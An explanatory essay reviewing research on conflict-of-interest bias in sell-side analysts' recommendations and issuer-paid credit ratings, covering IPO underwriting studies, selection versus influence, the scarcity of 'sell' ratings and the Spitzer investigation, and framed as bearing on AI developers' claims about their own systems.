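# Bias in the forecasts of sell-side analysts and issuer-paid credit rating agencies, and what it suggests about AI developers' claims about their own systems

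## Who are these forecasters, who pays them, and how can bias be measured?

Sell-side analysts work at banks and brokerage firms, where they predict companies' profits and advise investors on which shares to buy. Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Investors rely on both, but much of the money that funds these forecasts comes from the companies being assessed. A bank whose analyst covers a company may also earn fees from selling that company's shares, and a borrower usually pays for its own credit rating. Economists have studied both ties with data for decades, helped by being able to compare recorded forecasts with later events. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a related position, since they measure and forecast the abilities and risks of systems they sell.

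### What sell-side analysts produce

According to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sell-side analysts typically work for full-service broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients and on their own account. Buy-side analysts do similar work for pension funds, mutual funds and other institutional investors, mostly for internal use.

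Most sell-side analysts follow a single industry. They question a company's managers, customers and suppliers, build a financial model, and publish three main figures or judgements. An earnings-per-share forecast is the company's expected profit for a quarter or a year, divided by its number of shares. A price target is the share price the analyst expects, usually a year ahead. A recommendation advises investors to buy, hold or sell, though firms use different labels and some have four or five grades. Data services calculate a consensus forecast, which is the mean or median of the current earnings forecasts from all analysts covering a company.

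Institutional investors were long the main readers of analysts' reports. Mehran and Stulz (2006) pointed out in *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions* that these investors can usually judge a report and could write one themselves if they had to. From the 1990s onward, recommendations also reached private investors through websites and television, often without the full report's caveats. Mehran and Stulz also noted that institutions value an analyst's industry knowledge more than the stock picks and earnings forecasts. Researchers have mostly studied the picks and forecasts anyway, because those are easy to score.

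### How banks make money from research

Investors have traditionally not paid for analysts' reports directly, so the banks that employ the analysts recover the cost elsewhere, partly through underwriting, the business of pricing and selling a company's new shares or bonds. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, the lead underwriter investigates the company, collects orders from investors, sets the price and supports trading afterwards. Analysts help their banks win this work. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cited surveys of executives whose companies had gone public in the 1990s. About 75% named the quality of the bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst as key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. A company that chooses a bank for its analyst presumably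 expects coverage and hopes it will be favorable. The paper also quoted an internal Morgan Stanley memo, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 1992, which set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Trading commissions give a different reason for optimism. Any investor can act on advice to buy, but advice to sell is useful mainly to people who already own the share, because borrowing shares to sell them can be expensive. A favourable report therefore tends to be useful to more potential customers. Brokers also arrange meetings between investors and company managers, and investors reward them by trading through them. Managers decide whom they will meet, so an analyst who offends them may lose the broker these meetings and the trades they bring.

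In the 1990s these interests directly affected analysts' pay. According to Michaely and Womack, pay at most firms depended on an analyst's outside reputation and the revenue he or she brought in. The best-known measure of reputation was an annual poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, in which more than 750 money managers and institutions ranked analysts on stock picking, earnings estimates, written reports and overall service. Only the first two criteria have much to do with accuracy. Analysts who helped attract underwriting business could receive bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not.

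US rules have since removed the most direct links between analysts and investment bankers, though the same bank still employs both. Under a 2015 rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, bankers may not review or approve research reports before publication, and only the research department may decide which companies to cover (Rule 2241, summarised in Silverman and Klein 2026). The SEC explains to investors that analysts must also disclose whether their firm has an investment banking relationship with the company.

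### What rating agencies sell

A credit rating is a letter grade for a borrower or a particular bond. The most common scale runs from AAA (safest) to D (default). Plus and minus signs subdivide most of the letter grades, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Grades of BBB- and above count as investment grade. Some agencies mainly grade the probability of default. Moody's grades expected loss, which also depends on how much lenders would recover. For example, if a bond has a 2% chance of default and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the expected loss is 1.2%. Neither measure considers the bond's price, so a rating is not advice to buy.

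Borrowers want ratings because investors often cannot buy their bonds without them. Many investment mandates and bond indices require a grade from specified agencies, and insurers use ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against a bond. An insurer that owns a bond may welcome a generous grade as much as the borrower does, because it can lower that capital requirement, so a generous grade does not always mean that the seller has deceived the buyer.

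Under the issuer-pays model, a bond's issuer pays the agency that rates it. SEC staff (2025) call this the agencies' primary business model and say that an agency may inflate a rating to keep the client. The main alternative, in which investors subscribe to the ratings, has its own conflicts. A large subscriber might hold a bond whose price would rise on an upgrade, or might plan to buy new bonds and prefer a low rating that raises their yield. Agencies also issue private letter ratings, which they disclose only to the issuer or a limited set of investors, so outsiders cannot check them. Any of these conflicts can get worse when an issuer engages in rating shopping, approaching several agencies and using the most favourable rating.

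S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the credit rating industry. They accounted for 94% of outstanding ratings from US-registered agencies at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007, and for about 92% of the agencies' revenue in 2023. The 94% is partly due to the very large number of government bonds, many of them municipal. Excluding government bonds, the three firms' share of ratings was about 79%, according to SEC staff.

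Under SEC rules, an agency may not rate a bond at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous year, unless the SEC grants an exemption. This limits an agency's dependence on one client, but not on one line of business. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, cites a *New York Times* report that ratings of structured products (securities built from pools of loans or other debts) made up 53% of Moody's revenue by the first quarter of 2007. The law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so the people who use ratings are left to judge their quality.

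### Putting a number on optimism

Mehran and Stulz define a conflict of interest as a situation in which one party to a transaction could gain by acting against the other, whether or not it does so. But a reputation for accuracy is worth money, and an analyst whom investors no longer believe is of little use to the bankers either. So the size of any bias can't be inferred from the conflict alone and has to be measured.

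For earnings the standard measure is the forecast error:

forecast error = (forecast earnings per share − actual earnings per share) ÷ share price

Suppose an analyst forecasts earnings of $1.10 per share, the company earns $1.00, and the share price is $20. The error is $0.10 ÷ $20, or 0.5% of the price. Dividing by the price makes companies comparable, and it works better than dividing by earnings, which can be close to zero or negative. A positive average error over many forecasts means optimism. An analyst can be inaccurate without being biased, for example by forecasting too high by 0.5% of the price one year and too low by the same amount the next.

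The result of this calculation depends on which version of "actual" earnings the researcher uses. Suppose the company's $1.00 includes a one-off charge of eight cents a share for closing a factory, and the analyst was not trying to forecast such charges. If the researcher uses earnings before the charge, $1.08, the error falls to 0.1%. One-off items are more often losses than gains, so a researcher who includes them will tend to find more optimism. Mehran and Stulz warn that findings on analysts' optimism are sensitive to this choice.

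A recommendation contains no number to compare with the result, so researchers look at how the share performed afterwards. Michaely and Womack calculated the excess return as the compounded return on the recommended share minus the compounded return on a portfolio of companies of similar size. If the share gained 5% in a year and the portfolio gained 12%, the excess return was minus 7 percentage points, so the "buy" recommendation was poor advice even though the investor made money.

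Ratings are harder to score because default is rare. KBRA, a mid-sized agency, reports that it assigned 48,123 ratings between 2011 and 2025 and later lowered 153 of them, or 0.3%, to D. If each of 300 unrelated bonds had a 0.3% chance of default, there would be a 41% chance that none defaulted. If the true risk were twice as high, there would still be a 16% chance. The absence of defaults among a few hundred bonds is therefore weak evidence that the grades were right. In practice, borrowers also tend to default together in recessions, which makes the record even less informative.

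### Comparing forecasters, outcomes and reactions

The most direct test of bias compares an affiliated analyst, whose employer has a banking relationship with the company, with unaffiliated analysts covering the same company at the same time. A recession or a failed product affects all their forecasts alike, so it cannot by itself explain a gap between them. The result depends partly on how the researcher defines affiliation. Michaely and Womack counted only the lead underwriter's analyst as affiliated. Under that definition, if an "unaffiliated" analyst's bank is courting the same company, both analysts may forecast too high, and the gap between them will understate the bias. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, used a breakdown of each employer's revenue to measure how much it depended on investment banking and on brokerage. Their measure can capture pressure from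 deals that a bank only hopes to win.

A gap between two forecasts also doesn't show which one is right. The underwriter's analyst may have learned more about the company while preparing the share sale, in which case the higher forecast could be the better one. Banks may differ in skill too, so for each of 14 banks, Michaely and Womack compared its recommendations on companies it had taken public with its recommendations on other banks' IPOs. For rating agencies, the natural comparison is between the grades that an issuer-paid agency and a subscriber-paid agency give the same bond. Issuers pay for most ratings, so researchers have far fewer independent forecasters to compare with than they do for shares.

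Comparing forecasts with outcomes shows whether they ran too high, but not whether the forecaster's tie to a client was the reason. Nearly everyone who forecast profits just before a recession will look optimistic afterwards, with or without a client to please, and a thousand errors from one recession are in some ways a single observation. In an example from Mehran and Stulz, an analyst's model values a share at $100 when it trades at $80, and the price then falls to $5. If nothing in the model has changed, an analyst who honestly believes in it should like the share even more. The advice may turn out to be terrible, but the loss alone doesn't prove that the analyst gave it in bad faith.

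Investors' reactions provide another kind of evidence. Michaely and Womack measured the three-day excess return, from the day before a recommendation to the day after. The price should rise less on a "buy" from an underwriter's analyst than on one from an outsider if investors suspect bias, and more if they think the underwriter's analyst knows more. This measures what investors believe, and they can be mistaken. A weak reaction may also mean only that everyone expected the underwriter's analyst to be favourable, so the report was not news. And because a price reflects all trades together, the average response can be sensible even when small investors take the advice at face value.

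Investors' reactions can help show whether bias harms investors, which the other comparisons leave open. Investors who fully allow for a bias lose nothing by it on average. If they allow for too little, shares that affiliated analysts recommend should later do worse than shares that other analysts recommend. Agrawal and Chen therefore treated whether analysts are biased and whether investors are deceived as separate questions.

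### Influence, selection and sincere error

If affiliated analysts turn out to be more optimistic, and wrong, the obvious explanation is that the tie influences what they publish. This can happen without anyone giving an order, because analysts who know where their bonuses come from can infer what is expected of them.

Selection can produce the same pattern without any pressure. Say ten banks estimate the value of a company about to go public. The company is worth $20 a share, and the honest estimates run from $16 to $24. If the company hires the bank that said $24, the affiliated analyst will be the most optimistic of the ten, but will have held that view before the bank was hired. Michaely and Womack call this the winner's curse. Banks can also select themselves. Mehran and Stulz observe that a bank cannot join a share sale while its own analyst rates the company "hold" or "sell", so the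 banks that take part almost always have favourable analysts. Analysts who dislike a company may also choose not to cover it, which makes the published forecasts more optimistic than analysts' opinions as a whole.

Forecasters can also be sincerely mistaken. Michaely and Womack draw on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who described an "inside view" in which people judge a case by its own details and neglect how similar cases turned out. An analyst who has spent months on a company may come to see it as special. Analysts may also anchor on the price at which their bank sold the shares, so that a company they thought fairly priced at $18 looks like a bargain at $14. Sincere errors can also arise without closeness to a client, as when a whole profession shares a bad assumption about interest rates or house prices.

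The explanations call for different remedies. Stopping bankers from setting analysts' pay removes one source of pressure, but companies can still hire the bank whose analysts view them most favorably, and an analyst who sincerely overrates a company has no reason to change the forecast. The three explanations can also overlap, for instance when a bank promotes its most enthusiastic analysts and so never needs to pressure them.

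The size of the gap is not enough to separate these explanations. Forecasts from before the tie began can reveal selection, because an analyst who was already favourable did not need the fee to become so. A change in who pays is a good test of influence if the forecasters stay the same. Forecasters' private conduct can be evidence of whether they believe their forecasts, but it is rarely clear evidence. Mehran and Stulz mention reports of analysts who rated shares a "buy" while selling them from their own accounts. Those analysts may not have believed their own advice, or they may have needed the cash.

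## Do analysts recommend too favourably the companies their own banks take public?

Most studies of US share offerings in the 1990s find that they do. An underwriter's analysts tend to recommend the shares more favourably than other analysts do, though the two groups' profit forecasts for the next year or two differ little. Economists disagree more about why the recommendations differ and how much investors lose as a result. Much of the debate starts from Michaely and Womack, who tracked newly listed shares before and after analysts recommended them.

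### Buy recommendations on the IPOs of 1990 and 1991

Michaely and Womack studied 391 US companies that went public in 1990 or 1991 and raised at least $5 million each. Under US rules, the banks that sold the shares could not publish opinions on them for the first 25 days. Michaely and Womack collected analysts' recommendations from First Call, a service that passed brokers' daily research notes to professional investors. They counted first recommendations and changes of recommendation but ignored repetitions. About half of the companies, generally the smallest, received no recommendation in their first year. The other 200 received 360, including 214 "buys", of which 112 came from the lead underwriter's analyst and 102 from analysts at other firms.

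The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend buying sooner than other analysts did. In the first two months after the offering, they issued 75 buy recommendations, while other analysts issued 50. Between the seventh and twelfth months, they issued 5 and other analysts issued 21.

The table gives the average excess return on each group's shares, measured against companies of similar size. The t-statistic is the gap between the two groups divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 means a gap so large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups were alike.

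| Period | Lead underwriter's "buys" | Other analysts' "buys" | Gap (percentage points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% | 5.7 | 2.36 |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% | 1.7 | 1.55 |
| Three months after | +3.6% | +12.5% | 8.9 | 2.43 |
| Six months after | +3.2% | +13.8% | 10.6 | 1.69 |
| Twelve months after | −5.3% | +13.1% | 18.4 | 2.29 |

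The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, while other analysts recommended shares that had been rising. Michaely and Womack suspect that the underwriters were giving their clients' falling shares a "booster shot". An analyst could also honestly believe that a fall had made a share cheap, but then one would expect the share to recover, and on average these shares did not.

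The three-day gap is not significant at the 5% level. When Michaely and Womack controlled for company size, earnings news and the time since the offering, the gap widened to 2.8 points but was still significant only at the 10% level. This sample is therefore only weak evidence that investors trusted the underwriters' analysts less.

The twelve-month gap is much larger, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 8 points, so the data are consistent with a true gap of about 3 to 34 points. The medians also differ, at −11.6% and +3.5%, so a few extreme shares did not produce the result. Among the 125 recommendations from the first two months, the gap was similar, at 17.7 points, but with fewer cases it was no longer significant at the 5% level.

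Over twelve months, the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did about as well as those of a typical new company. The IPOs in the sample as a whole lagged similar-sized companies by about 5% a year after their first few months. Most of the gap between the underwriters' recommendations and other analysts' therefore comes from how well the other analysts' choices did, rather than from underwriters steering investors towards the worst companies. A "buy" from the underwriter seems to have carried little information about how the shares would do over the following year. The other analysts also had more freedom to choose, since a company expects its lead underwriter to cover it.

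Michaely and Womack also report a larger gap over the two years from the offering. The 63 companies that only their own underwriter recommended trailed their benchmark by 18.1%, while the 44 that only other analysts recommended beat theirs by 45%. But these returns are measured from the offering price, and many of the recommendations came months later, often after the share had risen. Some of the gap therefore reflects gains made before the other analysts recommended the shares.

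Differences in skill between banks are an unlikely explanation, because the pattern also appears when each bank's recommendations are compared with one another. At 12 of the 14 banks, the IPOs the bank recommended but had not led had a better average one-year return than the recommended IPOs it had led. If leading the offering made no difference, the chance of seeing this at 12 or more of the 14 banks would be about 0.6%. That figure assumes the banks' results were independent, which is not quite true, because one bank's client could be among another bank's non-clients.

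### Did the underwriters know more?

The opposite result was also plausible. The economists Franklin Allen and Gerald Faulhaber argued in 1989 that investment bankers have superior information about the companies they underwrite. The company may also continue to give the underwriter's analyst better access just after the offering, when outsiders know least about it.

If underwriters' analysts differed from other analysts mainly in having better information, the shares they recommended should have risen more at once and done better afterwards, with no particular reason to have fallen beforehand. Michaely and Womack found that these shares had fallen beforehand, rose less at once and did worse afterwards, although the difference in the immediate reaction could be chance. The within-bank comparison is especially hard to reconcile with better information, because the same banks chose better among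 companies to which they had less access. Underwriters may still have learned useful things about their clients, but if so, the advantage was too small to outweigh whatever was making their recommendations worse.

### The gap depends on what the analyst is forecasting

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied seasoned offerings, in which a listed company sells more shares. They compared analysts at the lead and co-underwriting banks with unaffiliated analysts. The affiliated analysts made significantly more favourable recommendations. They also forecast significantly higher long-term earnings growth, but only by 0.56 percentage points on average. Their earnings forecasts for the current and following year were generally no higher.

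The difference in growth forecasts is too small to explain much of the difference in recommendations. If one analyst expects a company's earnings to grow by 15% a year and another expects 15.56%, their forecasts of earnings in year five differ by about 2.5%. Lin and McNichols left open whether such a small difference could justify the more favourable recommendations.

Other studies broadly agree on recommendations and long-term growth, but less so on near-term earnings. Dugar and Nathan (1995) found that analysts at investment banks gave their banks' clients more favourable recommendations and more optimistic earnings forecasts than outsiders did. Michaely and Womack quote their finding that these forecasts were, on average, as accurate as the outsiders'. Forecasts can be more optimistic but equally accurate because accuracy depends on the size of the errors, not their direction. If an outsider's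 forecasts are 3 cents too high one year and 3 cents too low the next, and an affiliated analyst's are 4 cents too high and then 2 cents too low, both miss by 3 cents on average, but the affiliated analyst's forecasts are 1 cent too high on average.

Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) studied long-term growth forecasts around share offerings and again found affiliated analysts significantly more optimistic. Shares were most overpriced where affiliated analysts covered them. Hansen and Sarin (1996), by contrast, found no difference between the earnings forecasts of the lead underwriter's analysts and those of others. They concluded that concern for reputation keeps analysts honest around offerings. Lin and McNichols reply that near-term forecasts alone cannot settle this, since concern for reputation may restrain analysts in near-term forecasts but not elsewhere.

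A likely reason for the pattern is how soon anyone can check the forecast. A company reports its quarterly earnings within months, which makes any error in the forecast public. Nobody can fully check a five-year growth forecast until the five years are over, and a "buy" recommendation doesn't state exactly what has to happen for it to be right. Agrawal and Chen found the same split in a companion paper, where analysts at firms with larger conflicts made higher long-term growth forecasts but not higher short-term earnings forecasts. Analysts may also lower their near-term forecasts to please managers, who like to announce earnings above what analysts expected.

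### Did companies simply hire the banks that liked them?

The gap in recommendations could also come from selection, since companies and banks tend to choose each other when the analyst already has a favourable view of the company. Lin and McNichols quote an analyst who told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1997 that for every deal the bank Salomon had done in the past year, the analyst had personally turned down two.

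The within-bank comparison does not answer this objection. Suppose a bank's analysts make honest errors, overrating some companies and underrating others. The bank will win the offerings of the companies they overrate and lose those they underrate. Its recommendations of clients will then look worse than its recommendations of non-clients, which is what Michaely and Womack found.

They acknowledged that their returns data could not separate the two explanations, so they described their findings to 31 finance professionals with MBAs and asked which explanation was more convincing. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose strategic bias over the winner's curse (all 13 in investment management and 10 of the 13 in investment banking). The bankers' answers are interesting because they were unflattering to their own industry. Still, the survey measures opinion, and the respondents may have been repeating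 what they had read in the press.

Lin and McNichols compared how share prices reacted to recommendations from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Prices reacted about equally to their "buys" and "strong buys", but fell significantly more after a "hold" from the lead underwriter's analyst than after one from an outsider. If companies merely chose the most enthusiastic bank, investors should have discounted everything its analyst published, including the "buys". Investors apparently suspected that an affiliated "hold" often meant "sell". Lin and McNichols infer that affiliated analysts avoid the word "sell" to protect their bank's relationship with the company. This is reasonable, but it assumes investors correctly guessed what the analysts thought.

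Another test is whether favourable research wins business. *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* (Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier work by Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, which found that favourably biased recommendations did not increase a bank's chances of managing a company's later offerings. Agrawal and Chen note one exception, for the role of co-manager when a commercial bank led the deal. The finding counts against the idea that companies choose the banks whose analysts rate them most favourably. It is also a difficulty for the view that analysts inflate their recommendations to win deals, since the inflation seems not to have worked. A favourable recommendation may have been only a condition of being considered. If every serious contender already rated the company a "buy", extra enthusiasm would not help, but a "sell" could still have lost a bank the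 deal.

O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005) tried to avoid the problem by measuring how long analysts took to change their recommendations. They reasoned that a company has a good motive to hire a bank that likes it, but no innocent motive to hire one whose analyst is slow to report bad news. They studied US companies that sold shares between 1994 and 2001 and measured the time from the offering to the first downgrade. Affiliated analysts were slower to downgrade from "buy" and from "hold", and significantly faster to upgrade from "hold". This was true both when comparing different analysts covering the same company and when comparing the same analyst's treatment of clients and non-clients.

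This delay is better evidence of influence than more favourable recommendations are, but sincere enthusiasm could also cause some of it. For example, two analysts might rate a $20 share a "buy", the underwriter's because he thinks it is worth $28 and an outsider because she thinks it is worth $23. If bad news then leads both to cut their valuations by $4 while the price barely moves, the outsider will value the share at $19 and downgrade it, but the underwriter's analyst will still value it at $24 and have no reason to downgrade.

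Evidence from Britain supports the timing result. Companies listed in London must have a corporate broker, usually part of an investment bank, which advises them continuously on dealing with the market, so affiliation is visible all the time and not just around a share sale. In *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations*, Carapeto and Gietzmann (2004) measured how quickly analysts changed their recommendations after each company's annual results, when every analyst receives the same new figures. Analysts at the corporate broker's bank were again slower to downgrade and faster to upgrade. But Ljungqvist and colleagues, who studied recommendations on 6,337 non-financial US companies from 1994 to 2000, found little evidence that strong client relationships delayed downgrades after bad news. The finding may therefore depend on how researchers define the relationship and the news.

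Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar compared the same analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely admires a company should be optimistic in both. They found that affiliated analysts were optimistic in their recommendations but not in their forecasts, and took this as a sign that the optimism was strategic. Selection alone can't easily explain this difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because an analyst can honestly expect an ordinary year followed by a very good decade. But the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts' long-term growth forecasts was small, which suggests that few affiliated analysts were that much more optimistic about the distant future.

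Selection is almost certainly part of the explanation, since banks and companies choose each other. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the timing of downgrades, the treatment of "holds" and the mismatch between recommendations and forecasts.

### The size of the effect, and whether investors allow for it

Agrawal and Chen's revenue-based measure partly avoids the selection problem, because it does not depend on who underwrote which company. They matched revenue figures for 232 employers to 110,493 recommendations by 4,089 analysts from 1994 to 2003.

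A firm that earned about 12 percentage points more of its revenue from investment banking (one standard deviation) was 1.5 percentage points more likely to issue a recommendation above the median for the same share, from a base of about 26%. Dependence on trading commissions had a much smaller effect, about 0.3 points. The link with investment banking was stronger during the late-1990s stock bubble than afterwards.

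These effects are modest, but they probably understate the pressure on analysts in the cases that matter most, where the bank could win a deal. Revenue shares measure a bank's general interest in deals, so the estimate is an average that includes thousands of companies with no deal in prospect. The benchmark is also a median of analysts, many of whom had conflicts too, so any optimism they all shared would not show up.

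Investors seem to have taken this conflict of interest into account. Shares rose by an average of 2.4% over the three days around an upgrade to "strong buy", but the rise was about 0.3 percentage points smaller for each standard deviation increase in dependence on investment banking. Shares fell by an average of 4.3% when an analyst removed them from "strong buy", and the fall was about 0.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase. This pattern would be expected if investors gave less weight to praise from analysts with a motive to praise, and more weight to their criticism. Over the following year, returns had no systematic relation to the size of the conflict, which suggests that prices had allowed for it roughly correctly from the start.

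Lin and McNichols also found no difference in later returns. Bradley, Jordan and Ritter (2008) looked again at newly public companies and found little difference between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. These results are hard to reconcile with the 18-point gap in Michaely and Womack.

Part of the disagreement may come from method. Michaely and Womack counted a full year of returns after each "buy", even if the analyst withdrew it after two months. Lin and McNichols stopped counting when the analyst changed the recommendation or dropped the company, so losses after a downgrade did not count against the original advice. The studies also covered different kinds of companies. A company making a seasoned offering has a trading history, while a newly public one has almost no public record that investors can use to check what its underwriter's analyst writes. Investors may therefore discount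 analysts' optimism well for seasoned offerings and badly for new companies. But 214 recommendations from a single two-year period are weak evidence for this, and the true gap in 1990–91 may have been much smaller than 18 points.

Analysts whose employers do no underwriting do not always forecast better than those at investment banks. Agrawal and Chen cite Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), who found that shares upgraded by investment banks did worse than shares upgraded by independent research firms and pure brokers. But Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) found that firms with both banking and brokerage businesses were less optimistic than brokers with no investment bank, and Jacob, Rock and Weber (2008) found that investment banks' short-term earnings forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic than those of independent firms. Analysts at firms without investment banks still have customers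 who trade, and may have smaller research budgets.

### Small investors and large ones

Agrawal and Chen say that their results concern the marginal investor, the one whose trades set the price, and that some other investors may have been naive.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) separated large trades, which mostly come from institutions, from small ones, which mostly come from individuals. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did little after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", so they treated each grade as worse than its label. They discounted recommendations more heavily when the analyst was affiliated with the underwriter. Small traders took the labels literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and not selling after a "hold", and they made no extra allowance for affiliation.

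Analysts seem to have been aware of the difference between institutional and individual investors. Ljungqvist and colleagues found that recommendations were more favourable relative to the consensus when the analyst's bank had a relationship with the company, but less favourable when institutional investors owned more of the company's shares. Analysts also forecast earnings more accurately and reacted faster to bad news for companies with more institutional ownership. Institutions can punish a misleading analyst through their votes in analyst polls and choice of broker, while individual investors have no comparable power.

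This means that bias may do harm even when prices are accurate. If the price already reflects the discount, a small investor who buys on an inflated recommendation pays a fair price and loses nothing on average from that trade alone. But they may still trade too often, hold too few different shares, or keep a share that the analyst would privately have sold. Where prices do not fully adjust, as may have happened with the IPOs of 1990–91, investors who take the advice literally are the most likely to overpay.

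### The case for conflicted research

Some scholars think the conflicts had benefits. In *Conflict or Credibility*, Spindler (2004), a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, makes three arguments against the bans that US regulators had recently introduced.

The first concerns how a good company can show investors that it is better than a bad one. This is hard because US securities law makes it risky for a company to include optimistic predictions in its prospectus. The underwriter learns the truth during its investigation. If it is then willing to risk lawsuits and its reputation by publishing enthusiastic research on the company, investors can infer that what it learned was good.

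Spindler's second argument is that committing to optimistic research ties a bank to a higher offering price. The bank may otherwise prefer a low price that makes the shares easy to sell, because it bears much of the effort of selling them while the company receives most of the money. The third argument is that banks competed for clients by offering favourable coverage, and that a ban on this would make it easier for them to keep fees high.

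The information argument holds only if underwriters' enthusiasm was informative, and Michaely and Womack's returns suggest that it was not. Spindler answers that their two-year regression shows no significant effect of an underwriter's recommendation after controlling for other analysts' recommendations and the company's size and industry. This is correct, but one would expect the same result whether investors had absorbed the signal at the offering or there had been no signal. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan found that shares were most overpriced where affiliated analysts covered them, which fits the argument badly, since investors who had read an honest signal correctly should not have overpaid.

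Overpricing also weakens the second argument. A higher offering price helps the company, but if it exceeds what the shares are worth, the company gains at the buyers' expense. Executives said they chose banks partly for their analysts, but if favourable recommendations did not win later mandates, as Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm found, they were a poor way for banks to compete.

Spindler accepts that unsophisticated investors might wrongly rely on conflicted research, and proposes fuller disclosure and heavier penalties for fraud. But small traders in the 1990s took analysts' recommendations literally even though US brokers already had to disclose in their reports whether they had recently managed an offering for the company.

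## Why are there so few "sell" recommendations, and did the 2003 US settlement change that?

Analysts rarely issue "sell" ratings. Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, counted 12,840 ratings in June 2026 on the large US companies in the S&P 500. Of these, 59.4% were "buy", 35.7% "hold" and 4.9% "sell". Butters's *Earnings Insight* (2026), a weekly report for the data company FactSet, gives almost the same split for early September (59.2%, 35.9% and 4.9%). The "buy" share at the end of May, 59.5%, was the highest since at least 2010.

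Analysts were even more reluctant to say "sell" at the end of the 1990s share boom. A 2006 study by Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy, Maureen McNichols and Brett Trueman covered 438,000 recommendations that 463 banks and brokers issued on more than 12,000 companies between 1996 and mid-2003. At the peak in 2000, 74% of ratings were "buy" and 2% "sell", according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). By the end of June 2003 the figures were 42% and 17%. These figures are not strictly comparable with FactSet's, because they include thousands of smaller companies.

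### What an inflated scale does to a "buy"

Suppose an analyst has an honest estimate of how far each share will beat or trail the market over the next year. The estimates average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The analyst ranks the shares by estimate and assigns labels from the top down. The table shows how the average estimate behind each label depends on how many shares receive it.

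| Shares rated buy, hold, sell | "Buy" | "Hold" | "Sell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 20% (a balanced scale) | +7.0 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| 42%, 41%, 17% (June 2003) | +4.7 | −1.7 | −7.4 |
| 60%, 35%, 5% (close to the S&P 500 in 2026) | +3.2 | −4.0 | −10.3 |
| 74%, 24%, 2% (the peak in 2000) | +2.2 | −5.7 | −12.1 |

When 60% of shares get a "buy", the label should raise a reader's expectation by about 3 points, less than half as much as on the balanced scale. A "hold" becomes bad news, because most of the average shares are now rated "buy" and the weak ones remain in "hold". With the proportions of 2000, a "hold" is nearly as negative as a "sell" is on the balanced scale, even though the analyst's opinion of each share is the same in every row.

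At the time, many firms used five grades, with "strong buy" above "buy". If half of the 74% had been "strong buys", the average estimate behind a plain "buy" would have been −0.7 points, or roughly neutral. In the data that Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied, large traders reacted little to a plain "buy", so they seem to have read the scale about correctly.

A reader who knows the proportions of each rating still gets most of the information that a balanced scale would give. The labels capture 78% of the variance in the analyst's estimates on a balanced scale, 69% with the 2026 proportions and 58% with those of 2000. Readers who assume that "hold" means average lose more. Knowing the proportions also helps less if analysts inflate some ratings more than others. An analyst who raises only the ratings of banking clients rates those clients above better companies, and readers can't tell from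 a published average which ratings to distrust.

Barber and colleagues found that the rarer labels were more useful. Shares that the least generous brokers upgraded to "buy" outperformed those that the most generous brokers upgraded by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month. For downgrades to "hold" or "sell", the most generous brokers gave better advice, by 0.46 points a month. Differences in skill could explain either result alone, but would not easily explain why the same brokers were better at one kind of advice and worse at the other.

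### Reasons that have nothing to do with underwriting

Some of the skew may have causes other than bias. If "buy" means only that a share will probably rise, the rating can be right for most shares in an ordinary year. In September 2026, analysts' price targets implied that the S&P 500 would rise by 19.3% over the following twelve months. Analysts also tend to cover companies they expect to do well, and brokers have fewer customers for advice to sell.

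*The Problems with Analysts* (Choi, 2007) describes other reasons that are less innocent but still don't involve underwriting. A fund with a large holding may not want an analyst to publish a "sell" until it has sold its own shares. The analyst's firm may own the shares too. Companies have reportedly punished critical analysts by cutting off their access to managers, though Choi calls the evidence anecdotal.

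Analysts were already selective about "sells" in the 1960s, when brokers paid for research out of trading commissions. US commissions fell sharply after deregulation in 1975, and according to Choi, firms began to rely more on investment banking to fund research only after that. R. E. Diefenbach studied recommendations from late 1967 to May 1969 and found that "buys" beat a broad index by 2.7% over the next year, while "sells" trailed it by 11.2%. Diefenbach did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, but they are what one would expect if analysts kept "sell" for the worst cases. Investment banking therefore probably did not create the shortage of "sells", though it may have made it worse.

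### The investigation

In 1999 the SEC examined how firms handled analysts' conflicts of interest, and it reported its first findings to Congress in 2001. New York State's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, brought the case that changed the industry. He began investigating the investment bank Merrill Lynch in 2001, after internet shares collapsed, and looked in particular at its well-known internet analyst Henry Blodget. He announced an enforcement action in April 2002. Choi writes that emails uncovered by Spitzer's office showed that analysts held different opinions of companies from the ones Merrill Lynch published, and showed how far banking revenue shaped their reports.

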